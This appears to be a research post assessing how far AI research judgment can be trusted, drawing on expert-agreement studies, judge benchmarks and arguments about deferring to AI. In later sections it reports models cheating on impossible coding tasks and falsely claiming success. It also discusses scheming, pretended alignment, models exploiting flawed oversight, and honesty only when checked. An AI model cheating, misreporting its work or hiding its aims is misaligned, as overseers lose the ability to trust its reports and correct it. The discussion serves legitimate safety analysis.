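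If all the raters had made Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia and given the bad critique 0.9, a model that saw the error and gave it 0 would have scored worse on it than Opus 4. One such case among 1,461 hardly matters. But as models improve, they may be right in a growing share of their disagreements with the raters.

The ceiling of 85 allows only for random errors, so a model that shares the raters' biases could exceed it. If the labels came from single raters with independent errors, a ceiling of 0.85 would mean that two raters' scores correlate at 0.85², or about 0.72. A model as good as one expert would then score about 72 on LMCA, and only a judge better than one expert could score between 72 and 85.

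Cooper reduces the problem by re-examining her largest disagreements with the strongest models. If a model's reasoning includes a valid point she missed, she can correct the label, and the model gets credit. This works when a person can recognise the better argument once someone points it out, as with Aunt Dahlia. It can't help when the model's reason is too subtle for her to assess. It also doesn't uncover mistakes that she and the models both make, since they produce no disagreement.

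Training a model on the ratings makes high scores harder to interpret. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on expert ratings of 262 critiques. Its ranking error on other critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. Most of the gain in the main experiments came from spotting weak critiques, especially model-written ones. On one test set, the expert rated some model-written critiques 0.1 or lower. The untrained model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none of them that high.

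The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the model had not simply memorised a writing style. It could have learned to judge arguments better, to predict Cooper's opinions, or both. Scoring the model against Kastner's and Nguyen's independent ratings would help separate these explanations, but only to the extent that their views differ from Cooper's.

### What a consistency test adds

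ACCoRD compares a model's answers with each other, so it doesn't need expert ratings. Suppose one copy of a model says there is a 10% chance that some current AI systems are conscious. Another copy says there is a 15% chance that some are conscious and also have interests that matter morally. The second claim includes the first, so it can't be more likely, and at least one answer must be wrong. We can see this without knowing whether any AI is conscious, and the test would work just as well on a model that reasoned better than every expert.

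Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, covering probabilities and preferences. The index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved themselves. People still have to judge whether each constraint is valid, but that is usually much easier than judging the answers.

The test can't show which answer is wrong, because either raising the 10% to 20% or lowering the 15% to 5% would remove the contradiction. A model that applied one mistaken theory everywhere could get a perfect score. Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a subject, but consistency is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

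*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead measures how often a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an answer and when it evaluates one. This could show that a model states a principle correctly but ignores it when judging an argument, which a comparison of probabilities might miss.

Greater consistency might also make some models more dangerous. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, November 2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of them. A model with muddled goals is less likely to pursue them systematically. The post it responds to accepts that better conceptual reasoning could make scheming start sooner, but predicts that it would speed up safety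 research more. Scores on the index can't settle this dispute, because they would rise in the same way whichever side is right.

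## How reliable the experts are

The meaning of a model's score relative to experts depends on who the experts were and how the testers combined their answers. Studies without AI show that experts can predict research results better than chance but often disagree about the quality of the same work. They seem better at recognising poor work than at picking out the best. Averaging several people's judgments helps more reliably than finding people with more specialised expertise, but it can't remove a mistake they all make.

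### What "expert level" means in each test

| Test | Experts | Work and pay | Answers used as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | 171 neuroscientists, from predoctoral students to faculty | Nine pairs each, at least 5 seconds per pair | Average of individual answers |
| SciPredict | About 39 scientists, some far from their field | 405 questions between them | One person's answer per question |
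| Anger experiment | 119 researchers | 24 forecasts each | Typical individual, and average forecast |
| Which AI method works better | 25 language-processing researchers | About 9 minutes per pair, $50 in total | Majority vote of five, and best of five |
| Ideas about prompting | 79 language-processing researchers | About 30 minutes per proposal | Half of an idea's reviewers, checked against the other half |
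| Reviews in *Nature* journals | The journals' own reviewers | Ordinary journal reviews | Best and worst reviewer of each paper |
| Management pitches | 48 journal editors and board members | Eight pitches each | Individual average, and majority vote of about three |
| TasteVal | 24 researchers with direct experience | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading, then about 67 hours of work | Best of at least two attempts |
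| TASTE | Ten AI safety researchers | About 10 minutes per proposal | One researcher, after talking to a colleague |
| LMCA | Six raters, one of whom did nearly all the items | Seven to eight hours of discussion about 52 critiques | Individual raters |

Reaching expert level on TasteVal means matching the best of two or more specialists who each worked for over a week. On the test of AI methods, it means matching the vote of five people who spent nine minutes per pair and did no better than guessing. Whether a model beats the experts can also depend on whether their answers are pooled. In the anger experiment, a single run of GPT-4 ranked the effects better than a typical researcher but worse than the researchers' average forecast.

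### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two independent committees each review the same set of papers, about a tenth of those submitted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 2021. Neither committee knew that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. They reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23%), and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

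The committees agreed on 77% of papers, but each accepted only about 23%, so someone who rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with either committee about as often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.34. The agreements include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, agreement falls to 73%.

Many papers were borderline, so not every disagreement was a mistake. The area chairs, who recommended the decisions, could mark a paper that might move up or down a category. If we count disagreements over these papers as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16% of papers. But on 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous and the two committees still disagreed.

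The committees had particular trouble agreeing on the best papers. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. Random picks would have overlapped by about one paper.

The smaller experiment in 2014 gave similar results, with different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. The problem probably extends beyond NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used review records from another conference, ICLR, to simulate pairs of committees with three reviewers each, and got about the same rate of disagreement for 2021. A test that treats such decisions as the right answers will therefore penalise even an excellent judge on many papers.

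### Why the committees disagreed

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, later examined its scores. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divide each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. For example, reviewers may weigh novelty and rigour differently when combining them into one score.

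In this model, two individual reviewers' scores would correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence note that this is close to the 0.55 they found between the two committees. But each committee's score was an average over at least three reviewers, which should have cancelled out some of the personal opinions. For averages over three independent reviewers, the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The committees agreed less than that, possibly because the reviewers were not independent. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which could have brought their scores closer to each other's but not to the other committee's.

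Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with citations on a logarithmic scale). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

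Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and the reviewers were scoring quality, not predicting influence. They also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Those answers did predict citations among accepted papers, but only weakly (0.16).

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper does not lose out every time.

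### Do grant reviewers predict anything?

Grant applications are harder to review than papers because the research hasn't been done yet. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Neither the reviewers' ratings nor their written comments showed agreement on the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

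Other funders' reviewers have agreed more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 for US National Science Foundation programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 is perfect. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European research programme, reports high agreement even before the reviewers met to discuss the proposals. Pier and colleagues' results are therefore near the low end, and a tester can't assume that one group of reviewers is as consistent as another.

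Reviewers who often disagree can still be right more often than chance, and this becomes visible over many applications. In an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with about 15% fewer citations to the grant's publications, after adjusting for the field, the year and the applicant's record. The scores therefore contained information that a funder could not have got by counting the applicant's earlier papers.

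In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data using only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%. They argue that these are the relevant grants because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. In this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had more citations than the median and another had fewer, choosing the one with the better score would pick the more cited grant just 54% of the time.

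The two analyses are compatible because reviewers can tell a strong application from a mediocre one more easily than they can rank strong applications against each other. Screening out the mediocre ones removes most of the differences reviewers can detect, while luck still affects what each project produces. Screening may also have weakened the correlation between scores and citations among papers that NeurIPS accepted. This matters for tests of AI because experts who do no better than chance on carefully screened proposals may do much better on unscreened ones.

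### Predicting experiments without AI

Experts have a better record when they forecast a specific measurement. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how well 15 payment schemes and psychological incentives would motivate participants in a task that takes effort. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts predicted the sizes of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. An expert baseline on this experiment could therefore be much higher than a lay baseline or about the same, depending on whether testers scored the forecasts by effect size or by ranking.

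Researchers can also partly predict which published findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined forecasts for 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences that other teams then tried to replicate. The forecasters, mostly academics, first estimated in a survey the probability that a finding would replicate. They then traded contracts that paid out if it did, and the final price of a contract served as the group's estimate of that probability.

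Of the 103 findings, 51 replicated. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting replication, the markets were right about 76 findings and the average survey answers about 68. Guessing would have got about half right. Both the markets and the surveys were too optimistic, with the average market price implying that 63% of the findings would replicate.

These forecasters had up to two weeks to trade, money at stake, and access to the plans for each replication. That is far more than most experts in tests of language models had, and it is probably one reason the forecasters did fairly well. Their accuracy varied by project. The markets were right about 18 of 21 findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 11 of 18 in experimental economics, where predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right just as often.

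### Forecasts of AI progress

AI researchers' forecasts about their own field have often been too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) about various risks and technologies, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for 38 questions. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. For example, the specialists gave AI only an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

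A reasonable forecast can give a low probability to something that then happens, and the four questions are not independent, because fast progress in general would affect them all. But longer-term forecasts made later were also too cautious. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Specialists were more optimistic in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a major problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

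One-year forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most with a few years' experience in AI. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate outside benchmarks, expecting three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

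Some specialists overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

The 2022 tournament gives little support for choosing experts on uncheckable questions by how well they did on questions with known answers. People's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to how large they thought the long-term risks were, so it gave no reason to trust the worried or the unworried more. Over all 38 resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended past trends. With so few questions, only a fairly large difference in skill would have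 shown up.

### Testing for research taste in AI safety

MATS, an AI safety fellowship, tried to measure research taste directly when it selected fellows for summer 2026. Applicants for empirical research could take a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the test scores of 393 applicants with whether a mentor ranked them.

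| Result on the test | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

If we pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the higher test score 63% of the time (95% interval 57% to 69%). For a composite score of research skills, technical ability and soft skills, the figure is 62%. The test and composite scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so using both should work better than using either alone. If both scores are roughly normally distributed and independent within each group, the combined score would be higher for the ranked applicant about 68% of the time.

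These applicants had already passed two rounds of screening, the second based largely on their composite scores, which makes the composite look weaker than it is. For example, if the composite perfectly identified applicants who could never finish a project, the screening would have removed all of them, and the composite might appear to predict nothing among those who remained. The results can therefore show that the taste test adds information about people who passed the screening, but not that it would work as well as the composite on all 2,200 applicants.

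The test was also optional, and mentors ranked 26% of those who took it but only 11% of those who did not. MATS concludes that the result overstates how well the test would predict rankings in general, because the people who took it had higher composite scores. That reason is weak, since a narrower range of ability usually makes a test less predictive. The result could still be too high, because groups of mentors decided whether to use the test, and those who chose it may care more than others about what it measures.

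Mentors also seem to have seen the scores, since MATS notes that they disregarded the high scores of applicants flagged for misusing AI. If mentors relied on the scores when ranking the other applicants, the test partly caused the rankings it was supposed to predict. The flagged applicants, however, make the test look less predictive, because mentors ranked only three of them even though they averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Their scores also suggest that answers written with a language model's help can do very well on a test like this.

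Even without these problems, the comparison would show only whether the test's results match mentors' preferences. To find out whether the test measures good judgment, MATS would have to follow the fellows' research. It would then face the same difficulty as the NIH, because it would mostly see results from people the mentors had accepted.

### What makes a baseline stronger

Testers often try to improve a baseline by recruiting people with narrower expertise, but the evidence that this helps is weak. DellaVigna and Pope found no relationship between experts' accuracy and their field, academic rank, citations or experience with the kind of experiment. On BrainBench, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points among the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on an item. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* compared pairs of grant reviewers who had more expertise in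 an application's subject with pairs who had less. Both kinds of pair agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

The pairs with more expertise may still have been right more often, since agreement doesn't measure accuracy. SciPredict's chemistry results suggest that some expertise is necessary, and on the 2022 AI questions, specialists gave the actual outcomes more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. But once people know a field, further specialisation seems to matter less than testers might expect.

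More time probably helps, though most of the evidence is indirect. DellaVigna and Pope found that people who put more effort into their forecasts were more accurate, but such people may also differ in other ways. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the effects of review depth and reviewers' experience and expertise on agreement were small. In the LMCA study, Cooper's ratings moved much closer to the group's final ones when she rechecked them alone, so extra time may mainly help experts catch slips. A direct test would give the same experts ten minutes for some proposals and a day for others.

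Experts who discuss their judgments come to agree with each other, but this can be misleading because another group may reach an unrelated consensus. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement among NIH reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, close to chance.

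At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion and authors' replies had almost no effect on how much committees agreed. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. After discussion, the TASTE researchers agreed more often with people outside their conversation only when they were highly confident. To find out whether discussion has improved judgments, a tester should therefore compare groups that have not talked to each other.

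The evidence for pooling is much stronger. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The reason is partly mathematical. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose a treatment raises output by 10 points, and two experts predict 4 and 14. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. The variance of their forecasts is 25, and their average forecast of 9 has a squared error of only 1. If they had instead predicted 12 and 14, their squared errors would have averaged 10, and their average forecast of 13 would have had a squared error of 9. Averaging would have reduced the error only slightly because both forecasts were too high.

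Pooling therefore did little to improve the AI forecasts on which nearly everyone was too cautious. Each additional person also helps less than the one before. If the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had combined their initial scores, and their errors were independent, the combined scores would have correlated with those of another pair of committees at about 2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575), or 0.73. This is clearly better than the correlation of 0.575 between single committees, but it requires twice as many reviewers.

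Confidence ratings can identify an expert's better answers, but testers have to check what a rating measures. DellaVigna and Pope found that confidence helped predict accuracy. Among papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted later citations better (0.25) than their quality scores or their judgments of likely impact. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite. On SciPredict, experts' feasibility ratings predicted which of their answers were correct much better than their confidence ratings did.

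## What the comparisons show about relying on an AI's judgment

Suppose a model beats a group of experts on a test of research judgment. Anyone who wants to hand research decisions to the model because of that result has to assume several other things too. The full argument for deference goes roughly like this:

1. The model judges at least as well as the experts on the test.
2. The test resembles the decisions that people would hand over.
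3. The model judges as well, and reports its judgments as honestly, when the answer matters and nobody can check it.
4. The model's errors do not all lean in the same direction.

Therefore, people would do at least as well by following the model as by following the experts.

The direction of the errors matters because a laboratory makes many decisions. If a model's mistakes are scattered, the laboratory wastes effort on some projects and learns from the others. If the model always undervalues one kind of project, nobody will run those projects or discover that they were worth running.

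### Does the model judge as well as the experts?

The best support for relying on an AI's judgment comes from tests scored by outcomes. Models predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did, and on TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. On TASTE, which used safety researchers' preferences as the standard, the best model did worse than the researchers, though much of the gap came from four proposals.

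Some of the experts were easy to beat. One panel did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI methods works better. If a laboratory's only alternative were a panel like that, it should follow the fine-tuned system, which was scored against real results. Researchers who can spend a week on the question are a better alternative, but the test did not measure how well they would do.

Weak experts cause a different problem when their opinions are the only measure of a model's judgment. A model can easily surpass such experts, but their opinions can't show that it has. Differences between models also become harder to detect. Suppose experts pick the better of two proposals 65% of the time, and two models do so 70% and 80% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, the models will match the experts' choices in 56% and 59% of cases. The ten-point difference between the models shrinks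 to three, and a test would need about 2,000 pairs to distinguish a gap that small from chance, while TASTE has 92. If the worse model shares the experts' biases, it could even score higher than the better one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goal of AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, then notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Anyone who claims that a model has reached the top human level therefore has to say whose opinion determined that level.

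### Does the test resemble the decision?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number went up, as in TasteVal. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions that hold up. For conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about future AI systems, they can only think and argue about the work. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical parts of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Their record with conceptual research is much weaker.

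These categories describe how people can check the work rather than the skills it requires. Einstein's relativity required a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because mathematics and experiments could test it. So a model might already have excellent judgment on conceptual questions without anyone being able to confirm it.

Studying how performance changes as questions become harder to check can provide evidence about questions people can't check. In Carlsmith's example, a model is trained on physics problems of difficulty 1. If people can still check its answers at difficulty 2, its performance there is evidence about difficulty 3, where they can't. TasteVal made a small change of this kind by hiding the score from two models, which then seemed to do much worse.

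In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) are more doubtful about this route. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as choosing which research directions to pursue. For such a task, developers may train a model on a similar one that is easier to score. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is honest, and the substitute is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at the substitute by learning how systems behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, that skill may not help it design a better one.

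The same objection applies to treating a model's score on a prediction benchmark as evidence that researchers should defer to its judgment. A model that accurately predicts the results of experiments is useful for deciding which ones to run, but its predictions don't show whether any of those experiments addresses the right question.

The two papers also differ on how cleanly empirical work separates from conceptual work. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems could do a huge amount of empirical research on how models generalise, and that people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently well-defined tasks contain many small judgment calls. An AI that searches another system for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situations and how to interpret the results. A person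 who checks only the final number will miss a poor decision in any of these.

Both papers propose tests closer to the decisions in question. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from a finished research project, and comparing how well agents and people continue it. The test that asked models to work out the next experiments in four safety papers was similar, but no people took it. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and testing whether they can with an AI's help. These people would stand in for experts facing research beyond their ability, except that the testers would know the right answers.

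### Is the model as good and as honest when nobody can check?

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, considers the most complete form of deference, in which AI agents do most AI research and human oversight no longer affects safety much. Clymer compares this with continued human oversight, not perfect safety, because human overseers also make mistakes and can leak secrets or cause harm deliberately. Deferring is safer if the agents are more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, and also more trustworthy. By trustworthy, Clymer means that the agents are about as safe as they appear in tests.

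Clymer expects capability to be easier to establish than trustworthiness. Researchers could question the agents at length, watch them work for months, and remove a year or two of research from their training data to see whether they rediscover it. Tests of research judgment also provide evidence of capability, but they can't establish trustworthiness, because a model that answered honestly only when it expected someone to check would get the same score as one that was always honest.

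There is already evidence that models can be dishonest when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed. A researcher who asks which of two alignment agendas is more promising has no such check, and a model that can't tell might still answer confidently.

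In the comments on Clymer's post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI's arguments. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to point out the foundation's mistakes about AI risk. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on the subject, its judges give the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those judges' approval would learn to reassure them. According to Yudkowsky, training can turn an ability to check solutions into an AI that can produce them, but if the checking is flawed, the AI will exploit the flaws.

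Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would be bad. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* instead proposes training AI to imitate how people improve their opinions over time. An AI might first imitate a researcher working for three months, then help build one that imitates six months of work, and so on. Each step would be small, so the main risk to rule out would be that the AI was only pretending to share its developers' aims. Another commenter objected that many short efforts can't always replace one long one, and that an organisation called Ought had tried something similar with people and failed. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said it was meant as an illustration.

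The dispute then came down to whether anyone could detect the pretence. A critic argued that if researchers train a model until a warning sign disappears, they usually won't know whether they have removed the problem or only the sign. Clymer proposed training against one detection method and checking the effects with another, and accepted that this would be tricky. Test scores can't settle that dispute, but they could help with a narrower part of Clymer's proposal, which is to examine whether an AI revises its views in response to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. Researchers could test this by asking models and experts for probabilities before and after showing them the results of a real experiment, then scoring both sets of forecasts against later results.

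### When should the weaker judge win?

If the model is better than the experts, it may seem that people should always follow it when they disagree. Whether that is right depends on how confident each of them is. The weight of a judge's answer can be expressed in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right with probability p has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). On BrainBench, the models were right about 81% of the time on average and the neuroscientists about 63%, which gives weights of ln(0.81 / 0.19) = 1.45 and ln(0.63 / 0.37) = 0.53. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the judges' errors are independent, we can add the weights when the judges agree and subtract them when they disagree.

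When both judges choose the same answer, the total is 1.98, which corresponds to an 88% chance that they are right. When they disagree, the stronger judge's answer leads by 0.92 and has a 71% chance of being right, so at average confidence the weaker judge never overturns the stronger one. Asking the weaker judge is still useful, because an 88% chance of being right may justify an expensive experiment when a 71% chance does not.

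However, confidence usually varies between questions. Suppose the weaker judge is right 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 54% of the time on the rest, which still averages 63%. On that quarter, the weaker judge's answers have a log-odds weight of ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, compared with 1.45 for the stronger judge's. Someone who follows the weaker judge on those questions and the stronger judge on the rest will be right just over 83% of the time, compared with 81% for following the stronger judge on every question.

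This rule works only if the weaker judge's confidence is calibrated. If that judge feels sure about a quarter of the questions but is right on only 63% of those, the rule lowers overall accuracy to 76.5%, which is worse than ignoring the weaker judge. Overconfidence is a real risk, since SciPredict's experts were right only 30% of the time at their highest stated confidence. The stronger judge's confidence must also be calibrated, or nobody can tell when it is low enough to justify overruling that judge.

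People can measure calibration on questions whose answers they can check. To use the rule on a question about the risks of future AI systems, they would have to assume that a judge who is right 90% of the time when sure about experiments is equally reliable when sure about arguments. An expert's strong objection to a model's advice is a good reason to stop and investigate, but without that assumption people can't calculate exactly how much weight to give the objection.

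### What happens when judges share errors?

The addition also fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Two independent judges who are each right 81% of the time have a 95% chance of being right when they agree. If the second judge is a copy that repeats every error of the first, the chance remains 81%. Different models are not exact copies, but they tended to fail on the same BrainBench items, and AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did.

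Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could mislead a developer that combines research by AI agents to estimate whether its next system is safe. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the system is not scheming. The total evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but they could all be wrong if they assume the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave.

Even a small chance that papers share a mistaken theory can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" start out equally likely, and each paper has an 81% chance of reaching the right verdict. If ten independent papers all conclude that the system is safe, the odds in favour of safety are about two million to one. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case all ten would conclude "safe" whatever the truth. The probability of ten "safe"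 verdicts is then about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81¹⁰ = 0.21 if the system is safe and about 0.10 if it is not, so the odds fall to about two to one.

When all ten papers support the theory, the odds that it is right are even lower than the odds of about three to one that a single paper would give under the same assumptions. If the theory were right, ten papers with this accuracy would usually include one or two that reached the wrong verdict, so complete agreement is a sign that something other than the truth is producing the answers.

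Errors that are consistently in one direction are less harmful if people can correct for them, as researchers did when GPT-4 exaggerated effects. But a laboratory could not estimate the correction for questions without known answers.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Because agents can produce so much research, reviewers will have less time for each piece.

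Human researchers share errors too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, which physicists accepted until experiments and a better theory displaced it. They argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, since a mistaken judgment that a system is safe could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake. This argument is strong for safety assessments but weaker for routine choices between experiments, where a mistake usually means a wasted project.

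### How far do laboratories delegate research decisions?

The most detailed public account is *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Anthropic describes its own models. It reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. People still choose the goals, and Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgment about which ones to choose.

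Anthropic delegated to Claude agents almost all the work in a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

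Anthropic also compared models' decisions with those of its own researchers. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better in 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

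The researchers were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had picked moments when they chose poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were either weak or strong, and Mythos Preview also won 20% of the comparisons on strong ones, about two thirds of decisions would have to be weak for it to win half of all comparisons. A researcher would gain a lot by consulting the model only at the weak moments, but would have to recognise them without knowing how the session ends. The judge also saw the results of the researcher's choice but not the model's, because nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

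In its formal risk assessments, Anthropic considers whether its models could replace research staff. METR reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 assessment. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Even if all 16 employees had agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could have thought otherwise. A survey of researchers' opinions of a model is also weaker evidence than a comparison of their decisions with the model's.

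*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes CoBench, a test added in the August 2026 assessment that measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of a technical problem Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff, and it concluded that none of its models could yet do so. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these scores understate how often the models would succeed on ordinary problems. Because every problem has a known cause, CoBench is also a weak measure of how well models choose what to investigate.

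### Advice, filtering and the final say

How much evidence people need before relying on a model's judgment depends on what they let it decide. A model used as an adviser gives opinions and reasons to a person who can assess them and who makes the decision. A model used as a filter chooses which options people see. A model can also make the final decision itself.

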